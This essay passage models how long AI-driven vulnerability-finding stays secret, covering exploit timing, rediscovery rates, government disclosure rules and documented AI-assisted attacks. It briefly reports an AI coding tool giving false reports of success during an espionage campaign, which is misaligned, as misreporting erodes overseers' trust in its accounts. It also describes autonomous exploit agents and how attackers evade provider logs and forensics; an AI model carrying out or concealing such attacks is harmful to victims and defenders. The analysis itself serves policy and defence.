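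Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die that sets the stakes each year from 1 to 6. Take a flaw with a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4. If the holder acts on a roll of 3 or higher, it acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time, so the numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so the flaw is worth 3 / 0.52 = 5.77. A threshold of 3 is best. Acting on any roll gives 5.47, and waiting for a 6 gives only 2.94, because the flaw will probably stop working before a 6 comes up.

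Higher persistence raises the threshold because waiting is safer. Higher stealth lowers it because the holder can probably use the flaw again. If the stakes never change, the holder gains nothing by waiting and should use the flaw at once and for as long as it works. Axelrod and Iliev give criminals who steal credit card details as an example. States have more reason to wait, because a flaw can be worth far more in a crisis or war than in an ordinary year. Criminal groups should therefore tend to use flaws sooner than states do, though their attacks need not reveal that AI found the flaws.

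Axelrod and Iliev's main case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, so they judge that its persistence was low. Its stealth was good, because it damaged the centrifuges gradually while the control panel showed normal readings, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, because delaying Iran's nuclear programme was worth most before Iran could make a weapon. In their model, it is best to use such a flaw soon, which is apparently what the attackers did.

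This is a weak test of the model. Nobody measured Stuxnet's persistence, so Axelrod and Iliev estimated it after the event. They suggest that Chinese espionage went on even when little was at stake because the attackers expected either low persistence or high stealth. Since the model can explain early use in both ways, it is better at showing what a holder has to weigh than at predicting what a particular government will do.

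### How long flaws stay secret

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. To estimate how long a flaw stays secret, they used the 127 exploits that had known discovery dates and were either still secret or had become public through someone else's work. Their method counts a flaw that was still secret at the end of the study as having lasted at least until then, which avoids the bias in a table that lists only lags that have ended.

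Half of the exploits lasted at least 5.07 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53. To estimate the average, Ablon and Bogart had to make an assumption about how long the surviving exploits would last. They assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is as likely to come out in the next year as a new one. On that assumption, the average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84. They found no type of flaw or software that reliably lasted longer, although 127 cases may be too few to show a difference.

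In the median 12-month period, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. That is lower than the average life of 6.9 years implies, because a constant rate with that average life would remove about 13.5% of the stock each year. The two figures come from different calculations, so it's safer to treat them as a range than to choose between them.

The 6.9-year average is much longer than the estimate from Logan Brown, the head of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence. He put the average shelf life closer to one year, with a maximum of three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. His estimate was an impression rather than a measurement, and he may have been selling exploits for programs whose makers update them more often. Still, he had direct experience of the market, and BUSBY's records come from a single group.

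In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found rediscovery more common. They examined more than 2,600 serious flaws reported to the makers of four products and counted how many a second party had also reported.

| Software | Share of flaws with a second, independent finder |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 2 flaws out of 57 |
| All four together | 12.7% |

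Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their result and RAND's to differences in data and method. The two studies counted very different flaws. Those in *Taking Stock* were found by people who wanted to report them, often for a reward, and many of these people searched the same popular programs with similar tools. BUSBY's people were looking for flaws that others would miss. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers look for different flaws from public researchers and use different techniques, which would keep the overlap between their finds low.

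The time periods differ too. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived between the first report and the public notice, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second finds came within a month. The study's figure is therefore the share of flaws found twice within a fairly short period. A flaw that stayed secret for years would have had more time for someone else to find it.

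In July 2017, Herr and Schneier (2017) used *What You See Is What You Get* to correct the first version of the study. They had counted some Chrome reports as rediscoveries when Google's own testing system had generated the duplicates or one person had reported the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about how many of the flaws held by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, others would find. Nobody outside the agency knows which flaws it wants, so a rate from public reports can't simply be applied to the flaws it holds. The figures in the table are from the corrected version of October 2017.

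Neither study measured how often two parties keep the same flaw secret. If the US and Russia both keep a flaw secret and neither uses it, no public record shows the overlap.

If the hazard rate is constant, the share of flaws still secret after t years is exp(−λt), where λ is the rate per year. With RAND's yearly figure, λ is about 0.0576, and exp(−0.0576) ≈ 0.94, so about 94% of a stock would still be secret after a year. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, λ would be 0.576 and the share would fall to about 56%. The same sums for the rate implied by the 6.9-year average life give a lower share throughout:

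| Yearly rate (λ) | Still secret after 90 days | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0576 (RAND's yearly overlap) | 99% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.145 (RAND's average life) | 96% | 87% | 48% |
| 0.576 (ten times the first) | 87% | 56% | 6% |
| 1.45 (ten times the second) | 70% | 23% | Under 0.1% |

An exploit that needs several flaws is more fragile, because losing any one of them can disable it. If an exploit needed four flaws, as Stuxnet did, and the chance of outsiders finding each one were independent of the others, the exploit would have about a 79% chance of surviving a year at RAND's yearly discovery rate and about a 10% chance at ten times that rate.

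The tenfold figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured what AI has done to the rate. Wiz's quick rediscovery of the PHP flaw is only one case. The starting rate is also uncertain. If Brown was right about a one-year average life, then in 2017 λ was already about 1, higher than the tenfold rate in the third row.

### Whether AI makes holders use their stock early

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that a growing market for zero-days would lead holders to use their flaws sooner and for lower stakes, because with more people searching, an unused flaw would be less likely to stay usable. They also predicted that the price of each flaw would fall. AI search should work the same way, and their formula gives an idea of how strong the effect would be.

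The table below applies it to the two one-year survival rates, 94% and 56%, and keeps their assumption that using a flaw halves its chance of lasting the year. It covers the ordinary die and one whose six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The second die is closer to international politics, where rare events matter far more than ordinary ones.

| Chance an unused flaw lasts a year | Ordinary stakes: best threshold | Value of the flaw | Skewed stakes: best threshold | Value of the flaw |
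|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3 | 6.9 | 16 | 27.1 |
| 56% | 2 | 4.7 | 4 | 15.1 |

With ordinary stakes, faster rediscovery has a small effect, and the holder acts in five years out of six instead of four. With skewed stakes, the holder acts in four years out of six instead of two, although a threshold of 8 does almost as well as a threshold of 4. In both versions the holder still passes up the least valuable opportunities. Faster rediscovery would make holders less patient, but at this rate it would not make them use everything at once.

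*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post written after Anthropic's April announcement, asks whether holders would rush to use their stockpiled flaws before Mythos Preview's partners fixed them. The post offers no evidence that anyone did and gives several reasons to doubt that they would. One reason, consistent with the table, is that high-value uses may be worth waiting for even at some risk.

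AI may also miss the flaws that agencies value most. Chauvin argues that until now attackers and defenders have each searched a small part of a huge amount of code, so they rarely found the same flaws. AI can search nearly all of it. He guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. If an attacker had 20 typical flaws in those programs, only four to six would remain unknown to defenders. But an attacker's flaws are probably not typical. Chauvin says that attackers already look in places that public testing tools are known not to cover, and that some kinds of flaw are hard to recognise from the code alone, such as those that depend on exact timing. He also expects attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same AI model to find many of the same flaws, which would hurt attackers who rely on public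 models.

The post also suggests that holders who expect to get their own AI tools will value their current flaws less and feel less urgency to use them. But in Axelrod and Iliev's model, holders wait mainly because they fear losing the flaw. A holder that could easily replace a lost flaw would have little to lose by using one, even when the stakes are low. A holder with a good AI system might therefore attack more freely because it has plenty of flaws to use, whether or not it worries about defenders.

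Being able to replace cyber weapons cheaply would be a large change for a government. RAND estimated that one programme, JCW, would need about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The total depends on how complex the weapons are and how long the flaws they use last. Much of the uncertainty is about how often the programme would have to replace a weapon after somebody fixed its flaw.

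Such a government would still have to protect the AI system itself. Exposing one flaw matters little if the system can find another, but an attack that shows investigators how the government finds flaws could end its whole advantage. The government would have a reason to make its attacks look like ordinary human work, even if it no longer cared much about any single flaw.

### Rules on what governments disclose

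A government that keeps a flaw secret for spying also leaves its own citizens open to anyone else who finds it. The United States weighs the intelligence value against that risk through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose current charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board, with a proposal to disclose it or keep it secret. The board has members from the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The other agencies have five business days to say whether they agree with the proposal. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

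How often outsiders rediscover flaws affects whether a government should keep them secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws live long, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose what the NSA holds. Herr, who found a higher rate, told CyberScoop that the government should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively. Outsiders would find about 6 of 100 stockpiled flaws in a year at RAND's rate and about 44 at ten times that rate. Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure because a secret flaw is useful for less time and an enemy is more likely to have it.

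Landolt and colleagues mention an economic model by Canann that supports a similar conclusion. In that model, disclosure helps society only if finding zero-days is so cheap that attackers would attack even without disclosure, and if enough users install the fix. AI makes the first condition more likely.

The UK's process is similar but takes place largely within GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, which published an account of it in November 2018. GCHQ presumes that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and staff have to make a case for keeping one secret. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that handles the hardest cases, and GCHQ reviews each retained flaw at least once a year.

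Since September 2021, China has required the maker of a network product to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix exists and from sending unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. If the invented invoicing company had been subject to these rules, the ministry would have known of its flaw by 7 March, 81 days before customers did. In 2023, researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reported that the ministry's system passes reports to bodies including the Ministry of State Security, which conducts espionage. So in China, the coordinated disclosure that Anthropic and others use for AI-found flaws can also give the state early access to those flaws.

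None of these rules covers the ability to find flaws. Under the US and British processes, officials decide what to do with a particular flaw. An agency could follow the rules, disclose most of the flaws its AI system found and never mention the system. The US charter also allows agreements with partners that limit disclosure, so a company that sells the government an exploit can require it to keep the flaw secret.

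The number of flaws is another difficulty. The US government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the VEP in the 2023 financial year but did not publish how many it kept. Mythos Preview found thousands within weeks. An agency with a comparable system would have to either submit flaws in bulk to a process designed to judge them one at a time, or search only where it planned to use the results.

Governments have used restricted AI models, at least for testing. AISI had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published what the model could do, because informing the public is part of its job. An intelligence agency with the same access would have no such duty, and outsiders couldn't tell from its silence whether it had used the model.

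### Technical leads that came out years later

Intelligence agencies have kept technical advances secret for long periods. Three cases from cryptography are well documented because the people involved later published accounts or investigators recovered the evidence.

| Advance | Earliest known secret date | When outsiders had it | When the secret lead came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 (the idea); 1973 (a practical method) | 1976 (the idea); 1977 (a practical method) | December 1997 |
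| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | 1974 at IBM | 1990 | 1994 |
| The forged certificate in the Flame malware | February 2010 | A related method in 2007 | June 2012 |

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published essentially Cocks's method the following year. GCHQ did not disclose its earlier work until December 1997.

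Cocks's practical lead over open research was about four years, but the public learned of his discovery only after 24. For AI, the four-year lead matters more to defenders than the 24 years of secrecy, because it is how long an agency could do something that nobody else could. GCHQ gained little from its lead because it hardly used the invention, which protects messages rather than breaking into anything. A few mathematicians could do the work on paper, whereas training a leading AI model takes vast numbers of chips. An agency would find that harder to hide, unless it bought or stole a model that somebody else had trained.

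Differential cryptanalysis is closer to exploit-finding because it is a general method of attack. It compares how a cipher, a method of scrambling messages, treats pairs of slightly different messages, and uses the patterns to recover the secret key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. They showed that several ciphers were weak against it, but that the Data Encryption Standard, a US government standard that IBM had designed in the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, revealed that IBM's team had known of the method by 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. After talking to the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret, because explaining them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and this would have weakened the country's lead in cryptography.

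IBM and the NSA kept a powerful method of attack secret for 16 years while protecting their own standard against it. A government with an exploit-finding AI system might want to do the same, but it would be harder today. IBM could strengthen its cipher before releasing it, whereas a company that fixes software already in use has to send out an update, which attackers can study. Far more people also work on AI than worked on ciphers in 1974, and several companies are competing to announce the same abilities.

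In May 2012, security researchers exposed Flame, spyware found mostly on computers in the Middle East. It could pass itself off as a genuine Microsoft update because its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate, a digital document that verifies a program's origin. To forge it, they produced two files with the same hash under MD5, an old and weak hash function. In June 2012, Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI showed that they had used an unpublished variant of this attack. The forged certificate dated from February 2010, so the variant had been secret for at least 28 months. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame, but neither government has confirmed this.

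Of the three cases, Flame is the most like the situation since April 2026, because the general ability was public and only one holder's version was secret. Stevens and two colleagues had published a method for such forgeries in 2007, and in December 2008 a larger team used it to create a fake certificate authority whose certificates browsers would trust. Flame's makers got their certificate 14 months later, from a Microsoft service that still relied on MD5. Defenders could have prevented the attack by acting on the public method, without knowing about the secret variant.

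## What the absence of visible AI attacks does and does not show

Researchers could study Flame's secret method because its makers left a forged certificate behind. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI may leave no such evidence of the method. Suppose a thief uses the invoicing flaw on 20 April to copy every customer's invoices. The company's server would record the requests and their source addresses, but those records would look the same whether the thief had read the code for a month, bought the flaw from a broker or asked a model to find it.

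The public learns that AI found a flaw used in an attack only if someone notices the attack, an investigation uncovers AI's role, and whoever knows decides to publish. For most attacks, this doesn't happen. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

### How investigators learn that AI was involved

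The clearest evidence that attackers are using AI is in the logs of the companies that run the models. Customers reach most leading models over the internet, so the provider can see what an attacker asked for. Other evidence comes from the attack itself, the attacker's machines, or what criminals tell each other.

| Evidence | What it can show | If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately | Other limits |
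|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | The attacker's requests, step by step | Lost completely | Attackers can split the work between providers; the provider decides what to publish |
| Traces in the attacker's code | A model's habits of writing | Still available | Attackers can delete or imitate them |
| An attacker's exposed server | Tools, settings and records of past sessions | Still available | Depends on the attacker making a mistake |
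| Speed of the attack | Actions too fast for a person | Still available | Ordinary scripts are fast too |
| Criminals' talk on forums | Which AI tools they buy and what they think of them | Still available | Skilled groups rarely post, and posts seldom concern a particular attack |

An attacker who runs an open-weight model therefore removes the best evidence and can be exposed only by carelessness. The essay predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if providers' safeguards become too strict, or if most attacks don't need the strongest models. Open-weight models may already be good enough for some tasks. Lbath and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, produced complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

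Attackers who use hosted models can also hide behind somebody else's account. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, in which intruders ran models on victims' accounts, sometimes running up charges of more than $100,000 a day. Other criminals resell such access. The provider still has the logs, but the activity appears to be the victim's, at least until the victim notices the charges.

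An attack's speed is a poor clue when its traffic looks normal. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from the first victim's own addresses, and Mandiant worked out what had happened only by tracing the campaign afterwards.

Even good evidence that an attacker used AI often fails to show whether a person or a model found the flaw. Traces in the code can reveal that a model wrote the exploit, but a person may have found the flaw by hand and then asked the model to write the code. Only logs or a captured server are likely to show which happened.

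### What the documented cases established

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes the best-known case of criminals using AI on a zero-day. The flaw was in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, and it let an attacker who had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. Criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

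Several clues suggested that AI was involved. The exploit was full of textbook-style explanatory comments, had detailed help menus, and gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google said it had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit.

The published clues are stronger evidence that AI wrote the program than that it found the flaw, because the comments in the code show only who wrote it. Google's argument that AI found the flaw rests on the type of flaw. A programmer had written a mistaken exception into the login rules, an error that conventional tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting. A person reading the code could have spotted it too. Google may have had evidence that it did not publish. It didn't name the groups, the tool or the model, but it believed that the attackers had not used its own model,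 Gemini.

Nobody knows how long these criminals had been able to do this. Lbath and colleagues find that systems anyone could sign up for reached unattended discovery about five months after the first system of any kind did, which would put that point around November 2025. If the criminals gained the ability then, the lag was about six months, but the November date is uncertain by several months in either direction. The lag might have been much longer without those comments.

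The earliest large case came from an AI provider's logs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic said its coding tool, Claude Code, was used by the group against about thirty organisations, and that the group got into a few of them. The AI did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

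Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the attackers used its model. Outside researchers could not check much of the account, and some criticised the company for publishing no addresses or file hashes that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic said that the attackers relied mainly on existing open-source tools and that Claude's reports of success were sometimes false. The case is evidence that AI could run much of an intrusion in 2025, but only weak evidence that attackers were using it to find zero-days.

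In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating both the search for flaws and their exploitation with no person involved. Its investigators had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left open to the internet. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each fix, looked for the flaw that the fix had removed, wrote an exploit and launched it. It used several models, some hosted and some running locally, so no provider's logs could have contained a record of the whole operation.

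The server also held data stolen from victims, and the traces suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were, identify the operator or show that exploit_agent's own exploits had produced the stolen data. One comment in the settings called the system a pilot. The comments were in Russian, which Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* rightly says is not reliable evidence of where the operator came from. Because the system starts from published fixes, it attacks already known flaws (n-days), so the case does not show that its operator could find unknown ones.

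Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about another attacker through a similar mistake. The attacker's AI agent started a file server in its home directory, which exposed its session logs. The agent was using a DeepSeek model to look for weaknesses and tried public exploit code it had downloaded. An attacker who watched the agent more closely would have kept this hidden.

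AI's role in other attacks is unclear. In August 2026, an attacker began exploiting newly disclosed flaws in the print-management program PaperCut and eventually got into 395 organisations. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* treats this as an AI-assisted campaign, whereas Cybersecurity360 says only that the attackers may have used AI tools. In October, attackers tampered with refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets. Nobody has confirmed how they got in. No public evidence points to AI, but AI could have found the way in without any such evidence appearing.

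Publication also takes time once investigators recognise AI's part in an attack. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, since at least August. Google had described attacks with it on 30 October. If that was the first public account, it came at least 60 days after the attacks began.

### What the totals show

If many attackers had AI systems that found zero-days, the number of zero-days used in attacks should be rising. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked for this kind of change in data from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026.

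August accounts for much of that increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 for that month, so the other seven months averaged about 9.4. August could be the start of a surge or reflect a few campaigns. Google's researchers warn that single campaigns and software makers' release schedules can easily move the monthly counts.

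The total number of exploited flaws grew faster, from 10.5 to 18 a month. Google thinks most of the growth came from n-days (flaws that are already public), possibly because AI helps attackers turn fixes and public notices into exploits. That would be an effect of AI on attacks, but it takes a different skill from finding unknown flaws.

The zero-day count also lags behind attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a zero-day only if somebody has found evidence of an attack that came before the fix, and it says its figures may change as investigators discover past incidents. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that zero-day attacks last 312 days on average before disclosure. An attack of that length that began in June 2026 would come to light in spring 2027. A nearly flat count up to August 2026 is therefore better evidence of what attackers could do in 2025 than of what they could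 do that summer.

CVE records show defenders' use of AI more directly, though only part of it. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records that credit an AI system in 2025 and 2,290 between January and October 2026, but the 2026 records made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of each quarter's total. Over the same ten months, the total was 89,749, up from 39,638 a year earlier, and records that credit AI account for only about 4% of that rise.

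AI may have contributed much more than it is credited for. Google notes that CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and that cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a record. The security company VulnCheck found only 126 published records from the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported through Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Lbath and colleagues found that people with no earlier credit received 70% of the finder credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. AI could explain why there are so many newcomers, but the records don't show what tools they used.

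Even complete credits would reveal little about attackers, because a flaw that a criminal finds enters the catalogue only after somebody else reports it, and the record then credits that person. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. That rate covers flaws that defenders' AI has already made public, so it doesn't show how many flaws attackers have found with their own AI.

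### Other reasons for few visible attacks

Most attackers may have no use for new flaws. Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known flaws already get most of them what they want, so a cheaper way to find unknown flaws (zero-days) changes little. The seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 covered in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, fit this argument. The report names weak passwords and badly configured login systems as the common way in. Saxe's argument is weakest for governments, which were buying zero-days long before AI could find them.

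Saxe also points out that cheap chatbots did not cause the flood of scams that people had predicted. A reader replied that, according to FBI figures, reported losses from internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. But the rise began before good chatbots were widely available, so the figures don't show how much of it AI caused.

Attackers may also lack the other skills an attack needs. An exploit gets them into one system, but they still have to move through the network, avoid detection and take something of value. The PaperCut attacker gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. After PHP fixed its two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, many of them written by AI. This explanation will become less plausible as models improve, since Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's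 whole simulated attack on a corporate network.

Slow adoption explained the absence of visible AI attacks better in 2025 than it does now. A study by Dupont and colleagues, cited in the essay on visibility, found that criminals discussing AI online from January to July 2025 were generally sceptical about using it for attacks. But Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers probably use it "in some capacity". That could mean little more than drafting emails, but in May Google described APT45, a North Korean group, sending a model thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.

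In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-day attacks. Either AI models cannot yet find important zero-days on a large scale, or states and exploit brokers are already using AI-found zero-days without being noticed. He thinks the second is less likely because so many security researchers are searching with AI.

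However, those researchers would find the flaws but not necessarily the attacks, because someone who reports a flaw usually can't tell whether an intelligence agency has been using it. Povolny's first explanation is also hard to reconcile with the thousands of serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, unless he means only the models that attackers can get.

### How much a silent year should change the estimate

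Silence is evidence against hidden attacks only to the extent that attacks would have been noticed. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that attackers are using AI-found zero-days. Let d be the chance that such use would produce public evidence in any one month. After n months without any, the probability that they are using them is

p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

The term p(1 − d)^n is the probability that the attacks are happening and have gone unnoticed every month. The term 1 − p is the probability that they aren't happening, in which case silence is certain. The formula assumes that d stays the same and that nobody raises a false alarm. Starting from p = 0.5, it gives:

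| Chance of public evidence per month (d) | After 6 silent months | After 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.02 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

The result also depends on the starting probability. With d at 5%, twelve months without a visible attack would lower a starting probability of 0.9 to 0.83, and one of 0.1 to 0.06. Two people who started with those estimates would still disagree almost as much.

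The 312-day estimate gives a rough value for d. If zero-day attacks stay hidden for 312 days on average and the chance of discovery is constant, about 9% of the attacks under way are discovered each month. Investigators then have to recognise AI's part and publish it. If they did so in one case out of four, which is only a guess, d would be about 2.3%, and twelve months without a public report would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.43.

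That calculation is for one group that attacks quietly. If ten groups were independently doing the same, the chance of at least one being exposed in a given month would be about 21%, and the chance of twelve months with no exposure would be only 6%. Silence is therefore much better evidence against widespread use than against use by a single careful group.

Nobody knows d, and putting an average guess into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose d is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Using the average, 27.5%, gives a 0.02 probability that attacks are happening after a silent year. The correct method averages the chances of silence under each value before applying the formula, which gives 0.21. After twelve silent months, any attacks under way are almost certainly the hard-to-notice kind, so further silence lowers the probability more slowly.

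If Google read the clues correctly, its May case is public evidence that at least some criminals use AI for zero-days. The formula is still useful for narrower claims, each with its own d. An intelligence agency that runs its own model, uses few flaws and cleans up its code might have a 1% or lower chance of exposure each month. At 1%, even ten years without public evidence would lower the probability only from 0.5 to 0.23.

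The number of silent months also depends on when attackers could have started. Nobody could download GLM 5.3 before August 2026. If no attack using it had become public by November, that would be only three silent months, which at d = 5% would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.46.

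## How to estimate the lag

The causes of the lag can be combined in one forecast. A holder first has to find out what its system can do, which takes as long as the untested period lasts. After that, the secret can come out in several ways, and whichever happens first ends the lag:

lag = untested period + the shortest of the waits for an announcement, a leak, a legal report that reaches the public, and forensic discovery

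Forensic discovery here means that investigators trace an attack to an AI system. It can also end the untested period early, because an agent may break into something before anyone has tested whether it could.

### Adding up the routes

Nobody knows in advance how long each lag will be, but each route by which a capability can become public has a hazard rate, the chance per month that it reveals the capability if nothing else has. If the rates are constant, they add up to a total rate, Λ. The average lag is then 1/Λ months, and the chance that the capability is still secret after t months is exp(−Λt).

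The rates in this example are illustrative guesses:

| Route | AI developer (rate per month) | Secret state programme (rate per month) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leak | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Legal report that reaches the public | 0.03 | 0 |
| Forensic discovery | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.025 |
| Average wait | 1.5 months | 40 months |

A rate of 0.65 a month gives a 48% chance of publicity in the first month (1 − exp(−0.65)), not 65%. When a developer's secret comes out, the cause is an announcement 77% of the time (0.50 / 0.65) and a leak 15% of the time. The legal rate is probably too high, because the state laws keep companies' summaries of internal risks confidential. The forensic rate is close to the 2.3% a month roughly estimated above for one quiet attacker.

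The untested period adds to each wait. If every holder took 42 days to discover the ability, as the developer in the invented timeline did, each wait would be about 1.4 months longer.

### Median and mean

Suppose that nine in ten of the first holders of a new ability are developers, whose abilities become public after 1.5 months on average, and the tenth is a secret state programme, for which the average is 40 months. Half of all new abilities would then be public within about 1.2 months of the holder learning of them, but the mean wait would be 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 40, or about 5.4 months. The state programmes account for four of those months.

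The median shows how soon the public typically hears of a new ability, but the mean is more useful for judging how much is hidden at any one time. If one new holder gained the ability every month for many years, an average of 5.4 holders would have a secret ability at any moment. Four of them, or about three-quarters, would be state programmes, even though state programmes would be only a tenth of all holders.

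The balance also shifts as a secret ages:

| Months since the holder learned of the ability | Share still hidden | Chance that a hidden one belongs to a state programme | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 5.4 months |
| 1 | 57% | 17% | 8.1 months |
| 3 | 22% | 42% | 17.7 months |
| 6 | 10% | 83% | 33.3 months |
| 12 | 7% | Over 99% | 39.8 months |

In this example, an ability that has stayed hidden for a year almost certainly belongs to a state programme and will probably stay hidden for years more. Outsiders can't apply this to a particular case, because they don't know which abilities are hidden, but they can infer that state programmes are likely to hold most of the abilities that stay hidden that long.

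### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Median wait (months) | Mean wait (months) | Still hidden after a year | Chance that a year-old secret belongs to a state programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5.4 | 7% | Over 99% |
| Developers' announcement rate halves | 2.0 | 6.3 | 8% | 91% |
| Developers never announce | 5.2 | 10.0 | 22% | 33% |
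| Developers' leak rate doubles | 1.1 | 5.2 | 7% | Over 99% |
| No legal reports | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7% | Over 99% |
| State programmes never leak | 1.2 | 6.4 | 8% | Over 99% |
| Forensic rate for state programmes halves | 1.2 | 8.1 | 8% | Over 99% |
| Forensic rate for state programmes doubles | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6% | Over 99% |
| One holder in a hundred is a state programme | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1% | 95% |
| Half of holders are state programmes | 3.7 | 20.8 | 37% | Over 99% |

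The median lag depends mostly on how quickly developers announce the ability, and the mean on how many secret programmes there are and how well they are hidden. The inputs that affect the mean most have the least evidence. Nobody outside government can say whether state programmes make up 1% or 50% of holders, and that difference alone moves the mean from about 2 months to about 21.

In the row where developers never announce, the conclusion about old secrets reverses, and two-thirds of the abilities hidden for a year belong to developers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future leading models for internal use only. The sources also said that both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their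 public ones. A company that kept its models internal might still announce some abilities, but it would lose its commercial reason to do so.

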